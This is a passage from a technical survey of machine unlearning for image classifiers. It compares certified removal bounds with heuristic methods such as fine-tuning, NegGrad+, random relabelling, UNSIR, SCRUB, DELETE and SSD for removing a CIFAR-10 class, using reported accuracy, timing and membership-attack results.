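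Certificates also depend on what the operator has kept. Sekhari and colleagues do without the retain set, but they store the matrix of second derivatives, which has d² entries. That is about 100 megabytes for the ten-class head and over 400 terabytes for a ResNet-18. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that some such record is unavoidable for several standard learning algorithms. Different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have a median of 5, but without the 9 their medians are 3 and 4.5. Someone who has only the original median, 5, and the deleted value, 9, can't tell which new median is right.

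### Influence functions for features and labels

The term H⁻¹Δ in the Newton step has a longer history in statistics, where it is known as an *influence function*. It estimates how the optimal weights would shift if one example counted slightly more or less. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, use it to correct examples as well as delete them. If Z is the set of faulty examples and Z̃ the corrected versions, their second-order update is

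w_u = w_o − H⁻¹ (Σ ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ ∇ℓ(z))

with the first sum over Z̃ and the second over Z. Leaving Z̃ empty deletes the examples. A first-order version replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant, which saves most of the computation but leaves the operator to find a suitable step size.

This could help if a label is faulty, for instance if many examples labeled "automobile" are really trucks. The certificate again requires a strongly convex loss. For the second-order update, the bound on the remaining gradient grows with the square of the number of examples changed.

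For neural networks, Warnecke and colleagues rely on experiments. They swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, trained a network with 1.8 million weights on the result, and then tested two methods of correcting the network by updating only its last, fully connected layers. With 2,500 wrong labels, both methods brought accuracy close to that of a clean network in about 10 and 21 seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. With 10,000 wrong labels, neither method could repair the model sufficiently. Removing a whole CIFAR-10 class falls between these two cases, since each class has 5,000 training images. Warnecke and colleagues expect such a limit, because an update that could handle changes of any size could replace training.

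### Fisher noise and the information that remains

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, apply similar ideas to deep networks and to whole classes. They measure the information that remains by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unlearned and the retrained distributions, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in nats. A certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0 implies a divergence of at most one nat, and the divergence limits how much information any test on the weights can extract.

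Their derivation starts from the assumption that the loss is quadratic near the trained weights. Once training has converged, the ideal correction is then the Newton step, plus some noise to cover the error in the approximation. A deep network's matrix of second derivatives is too large to compute, so they replace it with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, F. Each entry measures how sensitive the network's predictions on the retain set are to one weight. This turned out to be too crude for the Newton step, and they dropped the step and kept only the noise:

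w_u = w_o + s · F^(−1/4) · n

Here n is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and s sets its overall strength. Weights that matter little to the retain classes receive the most noise, which should destroy those that were useful mainly for automobiles. For noise with covariance Σ, the remaining information is at most

½ · E[(w_o − w_r)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w_o − w_r)]

where w_r are the weights that the same random seed would give without the forget set. The bound is small if the original and retrained weights are close compared with the noise.

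Golatkar and colleagues tested this on a small network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then trained on CIFAR-10. After they removed a class, the network mislabelled all of that class's training images, as a retrained network would. It also mislabelled 2.6% of the retained training images, while the retrained network mislabelled none. Test error over all ten classes was 23.7%, compared with 21.1% after retraining.

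The information bound was about 458,000 nats for the class, compared with 33,000 for 100 images from one class. The first figure is enough, in principle, to store about 27 uncompressed CIFAR-10 photographs. On a set of ten celebrities' faces, the bound for removing one person was 13,200 nats, still thousands of times what a useful certificate would allow. The true amount of information may be far smaller than these bounds. The derivation assumes that the forget set is a small part of the data, "lest one is better-off re-training than forgetting", and a tenth of the dataset only loosely fits that assumption.

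### Certificates for neural networks

Earlier certificates for non-convex losses mostly required a smooth loss and a known limit on how quickly its gradient changes, which is hard to obtain for a modern network. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, remove both requirements. Their main method works as follows:

1. The program scales the original weight vector down, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀.
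2. It trains for T steps on the retain set. In each step it limits the gradient to length C₁ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. It can also shrink the weights towards zero.
3. Once the noise is sufficient for the chosen ε and δ, it continues with ordinary training on the retain set.

After the first step, a model trained with automobiles and one trained without them are at most 2C₀ apart. The later steps never use the forget set, so they treat both models alike, and the noise gradually hides the difference. Without the shrinking, and with learning rate η, the guarantee holds if

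σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

This formula does not depend on the size of the forget set, so the theorem covers a whole class with the same ε and noise as a single image. The Newton-step methods, by contrast, need more noise to remove more examples. As in the work of Sekhari and colleagues, the theorem compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps.

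Koloskova and colleagues tested unlearning a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, the size of one class but drawn from all ten. The networks were small, with 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10. Unlearning took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. In a second experiment they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and unlearned only a three-layer head. This reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy did not exceed 20% on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

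The savings are modest because the noise destroys most of what the original model had learned. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps and recovered only with further training. The settings for that run halve the weights at every step, so the direct contribution of the original weights shrinks to about a billionth. It seems unlikely that much of the original model could survive this, although Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to retained information. The noise also grows with the size of the network. At σ = 0.25, the noise in a single step has a typical length of 35 for a network with 20,000 weights, which already exceeds the limit of 20 on the original weight vector. For the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, it would be about 830.

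### What a loose certificate is worth

The strongest argument for accepting a loose bound is that the actual difference may be far below it. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the true remaining gradient was much smaller than even the bound computed from the data. They see this as a reason to look for tighter proofs. An operator could also see it as a reason to expect removal to work better than the certificate guarantees, though the experiment removed individual digit images and small batches, not a whole class.

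A certificate with a moderate ε can still be useful. At ε = 3, an attacker can raise a 1% suspicion to at most 17%, whatever test they use. Experiments cannot give that assurance, because the next attack may be better than those tried. With Guo and colleagues' method, the operator can also use the budget to determine when to stop updating and retrain, which an uncertified method does not allow.

Another defence is that the standard definition assumes an unrealistically strong attacker. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) point out in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that it protects the deleted data even from someone who has the entire retain set. They propose a guarantee against attackers who can obtain only what the system stores, so a system that keeps less data has less to protect. They also give an exact algorithm that meets this guarantee for linear classification. Guo and colleagues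 likewise accept that less demanding notions of removal may satisfy a data owner equally well in practice.

These arguments do not justify relying on a bound of e^50 or 458,000 nats. With a bound this loose, an operator has to show by experiment that the class is gone, as if there were no certificate. Even a tight bound holds only if the operator drew the noise b and kept it secret, since anyone who knows b can subtract it and examine the gradient underneath. Outsiders cannot check this from the finished weights, just as they cannot check that a model was retrained.

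## The view that adjusting the weights is enough

Most class-removal methods come without a proof that they work. The operator spends a few seconds or minutes changing the original model's weights, then tests whether the class is gone. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this usually means a short extra round of training in which the automobile images are left out, given wrong labels, or used to move the weights in the opposite direction from usual.

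The case for adjusting the weights is mostly practical. An operator has to set up SISA, ARCANE or the noise for Guo and colleagues' certificate before training begins, so none of these helps with a model already in use. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Unlearn* that companies deployed many services based on deep networks without unlearning in mind. Those companies need methods that assume nothing about the original training.

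Adjusting the weights also takes little computation. When Zheng and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, retraining took 1,972 seconds, and the four methods from their tests that this section explains took 4% to 10% of that time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, retraining took more than four hours and the same methods took 1% to 5% of that time. Methods with proven bounds can be slower than retraining. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Fisher noise method of Golatkar and colleagues took over two hours on a ResNet-18, compared with about ten minutes for retraining, and left a retain accuracy of 10.85%, roughly the same as guessing.

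Supporters add that the finished model's behaviour is what matters, and that researchers can measure how closely it matches that of a retrained model. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) try to reproduce the decisions a retrained model would make, rather than look for the weights that hold the information about a class. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) think the right target depends on the purpose. If the forget set taught the model a harmful bias, the error on that set should be as high as possible. If the aim is privacy, the error should only be as high as after retraining, because an unusually high error on an example can reveal that the example was removed. They also cite an argument by Goel and colleagues that retraining with different settings gives different models, so a method may score worse merely because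 it fails to match one particular retrained model.

### The gradient behind the methods

The simplest methods all use the cross-entropy loss, and one derivative explains most of their behaviour. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss for an image with label y gives

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit z_k is −1 if k is the label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. Their sum is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class, which is the gradient used earlier for the SUV example.

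When the network gives an image's labelled class a probability of 0.98, training pushes that class's logit up with a strength of only 0.02, compared with 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. Ordinary training therefore pushes hardest on the images the network gets wrong, and almost stops pushing once it gets them right.

### Fine-tuning on the retain set

The simplest method is to continue ordinary training without the automobiles. The operator needs the retain set but not the forget set, and minimises the usual loss:

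L = (1/|D_r|) Σ −log p_y(x), summing over D_r

As in retraining, every image lowers the automobile bias by η times the probability that the model gives to "automobile". This probability is already tiny, perhaps 0.02 for a typical truck, practically zero for a frog, and about 0.002 on average over the nine classes.

A rough calculation shows how slow this is. Suppose that only the automobile bias changes, the learning rate is 0.1, and the network gives a typical automobile a probability of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1. To make the odds even, the bias must fall by 3.9. The updates shrink as the bias falls, because their size depends on a probability that falls with it, so each further unit takes 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. The whole reduction takes about 240,000 updates, or 680 passes through the retain set in batches of 128. Real fine-tuning is much faster because the weight vectors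 and shared layers also change, but it slows down in the same way.

Tarun and colleagues credit fine-tuning as an unlearning method to Golatkar and colleagues. Its early results on whole classes depended heavily on how long and how aggressively experimenters trained the model. In the 2021 tests by Tarun and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced a ResNet-18's forget accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 81.01% to only 24.55%. When they removed seven of the ten classes, forget accuracy did not fall. In 2023, Chen and colleagues used a large learning rate and reduced forget accuracy on the training images to 0.22%, but fine-tuning took much longer than the other quick methods they tested. A membership inference attack still identified many of the forgotten images as training data.

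Tarun and colleagues also tested how quickly each model relearned the class, using 500 random training images in each pass. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 regained its original accuracy on the class after 8 passes, whereas the retrained model needed 77. This suggests that fine-tuning had mostly hidden what the network had learned about the class.

### Gradient ascent and NegGrad+

Gradient ascent, often called NegGrad, trains on the forget set with the sign of the loss reversed. The operator needs only the automobile images, and minimises

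L = (1/|D_f|) Σ log p_auto(x), summing over D_f

Each automobile image now pushes the automobile logit down with strength 1 − p_auto and pushes every other logit up with strength p_k. The effect is small at first because a well-trained network gives most automobiles a probability near one, so the downward strength is about 0.02. This strength grows as the method succeeds, reaching 0.99 when the automobile probability has fallen to 0.01.

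Suppose a simplified model has two classes, automobile and truck, and updates change only its two biases, with a learning rate of 0.1. The probability of "automobile" takes about 260 updates to fall from 0.98 to 0.50, but only 28 more to reach 0.01. After that, it falls by another factor of 100 every 23 updates.

Maximising the loss has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the loss cannot go below zero, and the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches that limit. But −log p grows without bound as p approaches zero, so when an algorithm maximises it, the gradient stays at nearly full strength long after the model has stopped recognising automobiles.

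Accuracy on the other classes falls because the updates also raise their logits. Once the network gives automobiles a truck probability of 0.9, each update at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the truck bias by about 0.09. After 100 more updates the bias is 9 higher, which multiplies the odds of "truck" by about 8,000 relative to a class whose logit has not changed. The bias applies to every image, including ships and frogs. The error signal also reaches the earlier layers through the head's weight vectors, so the shared features change faster as those vectors grow. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) adds that the damage should be greatest for retained data that resemble the forget set.

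Tarun and colleagues again credit gradient ascent to Golatkar and colleagues, while *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) credits it to Thudi and colleagues. In the 2021 results, using it to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 left a forget accuracy of 7.44% and cut retain accuracy from 77.86% to 66.67%. In All-CNN, a small convolutional network, retain accuracy fell from 82.64% to 42.39%, and forget accuracy was still 13.47%. Retain accuracy on test images fell less in Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiments, from 84.83% to 80.42%.

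Gradient ascent can also overshoot by pushing the probability of "automobile" far below the value that a retrained model would give. Forget accuracy does not show this because it cannot fall below zero. Chen and colleagues' membership attack identified far fewer forgotten images as training data after gradient ascent than after retraining. They treat a rate this low as a warning sign because the forgotten images stand out.

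The usual repair is to train on both sets at once, which is known as NegGrad+. A common form of the loss is

L = α · (average loss on D_r) − (1 − α) · (average loss on D_f)

*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) explains that α sets the balance between the two sets. If the model begins to classify ships as trucks, the loss on the ship images rises and the retain term counteracts this with a strength of up to one. The total loss still has no lower limit, because the automobile bias can keep falling without raising the loss on the other classes, so the operator has to decide when to stop.

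Cadet and colleagues trace NegGrad+ to Kurmanji and colleagues, who noticed the same side effect with a related loss. Pushing the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones also damaged the retain set. Only SCRUB, which uses the original model as a teacher, did consistently well in Kurmanji and colleagues' first tests, which included removing a CIFAR-10 class. Cadet and colleagues later compared 18 methods, found that plain gradient ascent did consistently poorly, and recommended replacing it with NegGrad+ as a baseline. Their study assumes the forget set is a very small part of the data, so it is weaker evidence about whole classes.

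### Random labels and Boundary Shrink

An operator can avoid the unlimited loss by giving the automobile images wrong labels and training in the normal way. With random labels, each image gets a class drawn at random from the other nine:

L = (1/|D_f|) Σ −log p_ỹ(x), where ỹ is the random label

Suppose a network gives an image of an automobile a probability of 0.98 of being an automobile, and the image is then relabeled "frog". The gradient on the automobile logit is now 0.98 and shrinks as that probability falls, whereas in gradient ascent it starts small and grows. If the program draws new random labels from the nine other classes on every pass, the average loss is lowest when the network gives each of them a probability of 1/9. That minimum is log 9, or about 2.2, which gives training a natural place to stop.

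Random labels give the wrong answer, since a retrained model tends to call automobiles trucks. Chen and colleagues argue that they also move the boundaries between the remaining classes in random directions and leave the model unusually uncertain about the forgotten images, which makes those images conspicuous. The boundaries move because the gradient for an automobile labelled "frog" pulls the frog weight vector towards the automobile's features, which a truck largely shares.

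Researchers disagree about where the idea came from. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* credits Golatkar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues credit Hayase, Yasutomi and Katoh, and Kurmanji and colleagues credit Graves and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, random labels left the model with 10.40% accuracy on the forgotten training images and lowered its accuracy on test images of the retained classes from 84.83% to 81.81%.

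Boundary Shrink, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper, chooses the wrong label more carefully. It also needs only the forget set, and works as follows:

1. For each automobile image x, the program calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the loss for the label "automobile".
2. It moves every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(x, automobile)).
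3. It runs x′ through the original model and records the predicted class. For an automobile this will often be "truck".
4. It fine-tunes the model on the unaltered image x with the new label.

Steps 1 and 2 come from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. An attacker needs the change to be invisible, but here the altered image is used only to find a label, so a single fairly large step is enough. Fine-tuning then pushes the automobile logit down as strongly as a random label would, but the logit that rises belongs to a class the network already treats as similar.

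On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues first reported 5.94% accuracy on the forgotten training images, while accuracy on test images from the retained classes fell from 84.83% to 83.13%. On a set of ten celebrities' faces, accuracy on one person's training images fell from 98.57% to 1.54%. Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 times as fast on the faces. Chen and colleagues also offer a faster version, Boundary Expanding, which adds an eleventh output, trains the model to assign the automobiles to it, and then deletes it. It was 29.7 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10, but the model still labelled 8.96% of the forgotten training images correctly.

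Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, object that the single step often gets stuck before it reaches a good boundary point and is not guaranteed to find one. They replace it with repeated, slightly noisy steps that provably converge. For a whole class, the new search made little difference. On CIFAR-10, settings equivalent to Boundary Shrink gave a forget accuracy of 8.9% and a retain accuracy of 84%, while one setting of the new search gave 9.4% and 81%. The proof covers only the search for labels, not how much of the class remains in the network.

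Nahass and colleagues got much better results by joining the body of one unlearned network to the head of another and fine-tuning the combined network on the retain set. After one pass, forget accuracy was zero and retain accuracy was 90.7%.

### UNSIR: noise in place of the forgotten images

Gradient ascent and relabelling both need the forget set, but an operator who has promised to delete someone's photographs may no longer have them or be allowed to use them. Tarun and colleagues designed UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair) for this situation. It needs the original model and a sample of the retain set.

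The first stage creates a substitute for the missing images. The program freezes the model's weights, starts from random noise N in the shape of a batch of images, and adjusts the pixel values to minimise

−ℓ(N, automobile) + λ‖N‖

The first term maximizes the model's loss for the label "automobile", which produces patterns that the model gives a very low probability of being an automobile. The second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. Otherwise the network could learn to label images with extreme values as automobiles.

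In the *impair* stage, the program labels this noise "automobile", mixes it with retained images, and trains the network for one pass at a high learning rate. The network assigns the noise almost no probability of being an automobile, so the gradient on that logit is close to −1, the largest magnitude cross-entropy allows. Training attaches the label to patterns that previously counted against it, which overwrites what the network had learned from real automobiles. The *repair* stage is one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the retained images.

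The impair stage considerably damages accuracy on the retained classes. In a test with 100 people's faces, it reduced forget accuracy for one person from 94% to 2%, but it also reduced retain accuracy from 80.63% to 53%. Repair raised retain accuracy to 72.79% and forget accuracy to 3%. A second round of both stages reduced forget accuracy to zero but lowered retain accuracy by another two points.

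In the original 2021 experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, UNSIR reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and accuracy on the retained classes from 77.86% to 71.06%. It used 1,000 images from each retained class and took less than four seconds, 154 times as fast as retraining. The unlearned model needed 90 passes to relearn the class, slightly more than the 77 needed by the retrained model. It scattered the forgotten images over the other classes, whereas a retrained model tends to assign them to similar classes. The scattering is therefore at best a mixed sign, although Tarun and colleagues counted it in UNSIR's favour.

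*MUBox* (2025) describes a later method, GKT, that needs no real images. It replaces the repair data with a second kind of noise, which the program adjusts to minimize the model's error.

### How the methods compare in 2026

Zheng and colleagues tested four of these methods on the removal of a single class from a ResNet-18. The accuracies are on test images, and the times are shares of the time for retraining:

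| Method | CIFAR-10 forget accuracy | CIFAR-10 retain accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 forget accuracy | CIFAR-100 retain accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.20% | 95.53% | – | 76.00% | 76.49% | – |
| Retraining | 0% | 95.67% | 100% | 0% | 77.18% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 93.93% | 10.4% | 3.00% | 71.77% | 7.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 8.10% | 92.17% | 9.6% | 0% | 74.51% | 10.1% |
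| Random labels | 0% | 95.57% | 4.7% | 0% | 75.91% | 2.0% |
| UNSIR | 2.90% | 93.27% | 3.9% | 5.00% | 73.61% | 6.5% |

Random labels perform best on these measures. The remaining differences in forget accuracy are partly due to tuning. NegGrad+ had a forget accuracy of 8.10% on CIFAR-10 when the researchers removed one class but 0% when they removed three, while UNSIR's rose from 2.90% to 13.50%. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so the 3% and 5% in the table represent three and five images.

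Results on faces were less consistent. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs of 105 celebrities and removed five people in turn, repeating everything with ten random seeds. UNSIR left an average forget accuracy of 89.44% in a ResNet-18 and 35.52% in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Fine-tuning left 29.22% in the ResNet-18. In the transformer it reduced forget accuracy to 0.03%, but retain accuracy averaged only 77.12%, compared with 99.78% after retraining, and had a standard deviation of 23 points between seeds. Random labels reduced forget accuracy to zero in both networks and kept retain accuracy above 99.9%.

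Random labels had the best accuracy, but they look much worse when the test compares full outputs. Andreou and colleagues also measured the distance between each unlearned model's output probabilities and those of the retrained model. For the forgotten people, random labels had the largest distance of the six methods tested. In the transformer it was 0.81, compared with 0.56 for fine-tuning and 0.61 for UNSIR. The ResNet-18 distances are hard to interpret because they are around 1 even for retained people, whom both models nearly always label correctly. Andreou and colleagues caution that they present their numbers to demonstrate a testing framework, not to rank the methods.

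### What a passed test establishes

These comparisons measure how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one, which an operator would not normally have because unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. In practice the operator relies on a method's record with other models and datasets, and UNSIR's results on faces show that such a record can be a poor predictor of how the method will perform elsewhere.

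The reported times also leave out the search for good settings. Cadet and colleagues found fine-tuning a reliable baseline, but only with well-chosen settings. They ran three searches of 100 attempts for each method. If one attempt takes 5% as long as retraining, a single search takes as long as retraining five times. An operator with many similar requests could spread the search time over them, but one with a single request might do better to retrain.

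A weak test can also pass a model that has failed to forget. In the face experiments, a membership attack classified forgotten images as training data at a rate within five percentage points of the retrained model's for every method. One of these was UNSIR on the ResNet-18, which still recognised the forgotten people nine times out of ten. Stronger tests can find failures that earlier tests missed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that existing class-removal methods gave the forgotten class the right probability but did not reproduce the retrained model's probabilities for the other classes. An attack can exploit this difference by using the class most similar to the forgotten one.

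Tarun and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no provable bound on the information that remains, and that highly sensitive applications may need a formal guarantee. Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, random labels and Boundary Shrink also lack such a bound, so the only assurance for any of these methods comes from the tests that the particular model has passed.

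## Adjusting the weights with teacher models, selected weights and projections

Gradient ascent and random labels damage the retain classes because their losses contain no term for preserving performance on those classes. Later methods control this damage better. Some train the network to copy the outputs of a second network, some change only the weights that matter most to the forget class, and some remove chosen directions from the weights. Like the simpler methods, they lack proven bounds for deep networks.

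### Copying the outputs of another network

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives class k the probability t_k and the student gives it s_k, the loss for an image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(t ‖ s) = Σ_k t_k log(t_k / s_k)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class k is s_k − t_k, where s_k is the student's probability for that class and t_k is the target probability. In ordinary training, t_k is one for the correct label and zero for the rest. With a teacher, the operator can set targets for all ten classes, and the updates shrink as the student approaches those targets. The operator's main choice is what the student should copy when the image shows an automobile.

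Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use an untrained network for this. In their method, Bad Teacher, the student starts as a copy of the original model. It goes on copying the original model on retain images, but on forget images it copies a network with random weights:

L = Σ KL(M_o(x) ‖ M_u(x)) over D_r + Σ KL(M_rand(x) ‖ M_u(x)) over D_f

An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of very roughly 10%, whatever the image. Using these probabilities as the target gives the loss a lower limit, which gradient ascent lacks. However, the target doesn't match the output of a retrained model, which gives "truck" a higher probability than the other classes.

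Bad Teacher works much better when it uses the retain images. In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on test images. Bad Teacher cut forget accuracy from 97.00% to 0.30% and left retain accuracy at 94.98%, compared with 95.20% after retraining. Without the retain half of the loss, forget accuracy was 18.80% and retain accuracy was 87.13%.

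Relearning may undo even the better result. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied PRA, an earlier relearning method, to ten models from which Bad Teacher had removed a class. Accuracy on the removed class rose from at most 18% to between 70% and 98%.

SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, has only one teacher, the original model. The student moves towards it on retain images and away from it on forget images. With d(x) for the divergence KL(M_o(x) ‖ M_u(x)), the loss is

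L = α · (average d on D_r) + γ · (average cross-entropy on D_r) − (average d on D_f)

As in gradient ascent, the last term has no lower limit. Kurmanji and colleagues also found that the loss oscillated when they optimised all three terms together. SCRUB therefore alternates between one pass over the forget set to increase the divergence and one pass over the retain set to repair the damage. It ends with several consecutive passes over the retain set. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, SCRUB reached a forget accuracy of zero and a retain accuracy of 94.94%.

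A variant called SCRUB+R deals with overshooting. The operator saves the weights after every pass and, at the end, measures the error on held-out images from the same distribution as the forget set. The operator then restores the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to this held-out error. This is useful when only some of a class's images must be removed, because the right error is hard to guess. It should make little difference when removing a whole class, since the error after retraining is 100%.

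DELETE, Zhou and colleagues' own method, needs only the forget set. For each image, it removes the forget class from the original model's output by setting the automobile logit to minus infinity before applying the softmax. It then trains the student to match the result.

The SUV photograph in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.70 for automobile and 0.25 for truck, so its target is zero for automobile, 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 for truck and 0.17 for the other classes combined. The first update lowers the automobile logit with strength 0.70 and raises the truck logit with strength 0.58. A random label such as "frog" would have lowered the truck logit.

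Zhou and colleagues derive the method by splitting the divergence between a target p and the student's output q into two parts, where u is the forget class:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL([p_u, 1 − p_u] ‖ [q_u, 1 − q_u]) + (1 − p_u) · KL(p̂ ‖ q̂)

Here p̂ and q̂ are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. The first part controls how much probability goes to "automobile", and the second controls how the rest is divided among the other classes. DELETE sets p_u to zero and takes p̂ from the original model, so the second part starts at zero and grows only if the student changes the relative probabilities of the other classes. Relabelling also sets p_u to zero, but it puts all the probability on one other class.

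On CIFAR-10, DELETE had 0% forget accuracy and 95.03% retain accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues removed 20 classes from CIFAR-100, forget accuracy was 1.20% and retain accuracy was 79.30%, compared with 80.35% after retraining. They also weakened each part of the target in turn. Leaving a quarter of the original automobile probability in place raised CIFAR-10 forget accuracy to 37.30%. Dividing the logits by five, which flattens the other probabilities, lowered retain accuracy to 76.92%.

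DELETE's weak point is that it takes its target from the original network, which was trained on the images of the class being removed. If that network gives one of these images a probability of 0.9999 for automobile, DELETE has to base the target on how the remaining 0.0001 is divided among the other nine classes. That division may resemble the one a retrained model would give, but nothing in the method ensures it.

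Some teacher models are suitable only for removing individual images, not a whole class. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) trains the student to match the original model's average output on unseen images of the same classes as the removed ones. This is a sensible target when those classes stay in the model. If the whole automobile class were being removed, however, the average output would be a confident "automobile" prediction, so the student would still recognise the class.

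### Changing only some of the weights

Another way to protect the retain classes is to leave most of their weights alone. SalUn, by Fan and colleagues, uses the gradient of the loss on the forget set, L_f, to decide which weights may change. It computes this gradient once, at the original weights, and builds a mask:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂w_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

It then trains on randomly relabelled forget images and correctly labelled retain images, and applies the resulting change Δw only where the mask is one:

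w_u = w_o + m ⊙ Δw

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The threshold γ is often the median gradient size, which leaves half the weights free to change. The mask depends mostly on images that the original model fits badly, since these have the largest gradients.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, SalUn had a forget accuracy of 0.10% and a retain accuracy of 93.91%. Without retain images, it had 10.50% and 70.18%, worse than plain random labels at 1.60% and 82.18%, so the mask evidently cannot replace the retain set.

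Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, involves no training at all. It takes the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix as a measure of each weight's importance, and computes it once as an average over the forget set (F_f) and once over the full training set (F_D). The rule for weight i is

if F_f,i > α · F_D,i, multiply w_i by min(λ · F_D,i / F_f,i, 1)

With α = 5 and λ = 1, a weight eight times as important for automobiles as for the whole dataset shrinks to an eighth of its size, while one three times as important stays the same.

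The full training set includes the forget set, which limits the ratio of F_f,i to F_D,i. If automobiles are a tenth of the images, F_D,i is at least a tenth of F_f,i, so the ratio cannot exceed ten. A threshold of α = 10 would therefore select no weights on CIFAR-10. In a face recognition system with 10,000 equally represented people, the limit would be 10,000. An operator therefore cannot simply reuse the same α on a different dataset.

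SSD also has little basis for selecting weights when the forget set is a random sample, because those images depend on much the same weights as the rest. When Mirlach and colleagues used it to remove a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy on those images stayed at 100% and test accuracy did not change from the original model. The ratio distinguishes the relevant weights much more clearly when the forget set is a whole class, so this failure is weak evidence against SSD for class removal.

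Jia and colleagues instead reduce the number of weights before unlearning starts. They prune the network, setting its least important weights to zero, and then apply an ordinary method such as fine-tuning. With fewer weights, the unlearned model has less room to differ from a retrained one. A related version prunes during unlearning, as *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* describes. It uses only the retain set and adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

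L = (average cross-entropy on D_r) + γ Σ |w_i|

Each update moves every weight towards zero by the same small amount, ηγ. Training on the retain images counteracts this shrinkage for the weights needed to classify them. Weights that served only automobiles get no such correction and should eventually reach zero, whereas plain fine-tuning would hardly change them.

The penalty made little difference in Mirlach and colleagues' tests. After they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the removed images was 93.15% with the penalty and 93.39% with plain fine-tuning, against 94.28% after retraining. Test accuracy was 90.63% with the penalty and 90.23% without it, both about three points below retraining. The penalty might help more when a whole class is removed, since some weights may then matter only for that class.

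### Removing directions from the weights

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, change the weights in a single calculation. Their method runs a small number of forget and retain images through the network and records the activations, the numbers that enter each layer. For each set of images, a singular value decomposition of the activations gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the activations extend along them. The method subtracts what the two sets of directions share from the forget directions, then removes the remainder from the layer's weights.

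A layer with two inputs can show the effect. Suppose automobile activations point along f = (1, 0) and truck activations along r = (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap, since f · r = 0.6. If the weight vectors are (10, 0) for automobile and (6, 8) for truck, an automobile scores 10 for automobile and 6 for truck, while a truck scores 6 for automobile and 10 for truck.

Removing all of f from the weights would change the truck vector to (0, 8), and a truck's own score would fall from 10 to 6.4. Kodge and colleagues' approach first takes away the part of f that lies along r. This leaves f − 0.6r = (0.64, −0.48), or d = (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one. With the full removal of this one direction, each weight vector w becomes

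w_u = w − (w · d) d

The truck vector is perpendicular to d, so it does not change. The automobile vector becomes (3.6, 4.8). An automobile now scores 3.6 for automobile and still 6 for truck, so the layer labels it a truck, as a retrained model often would. A truck's scores for both classes stay the same.

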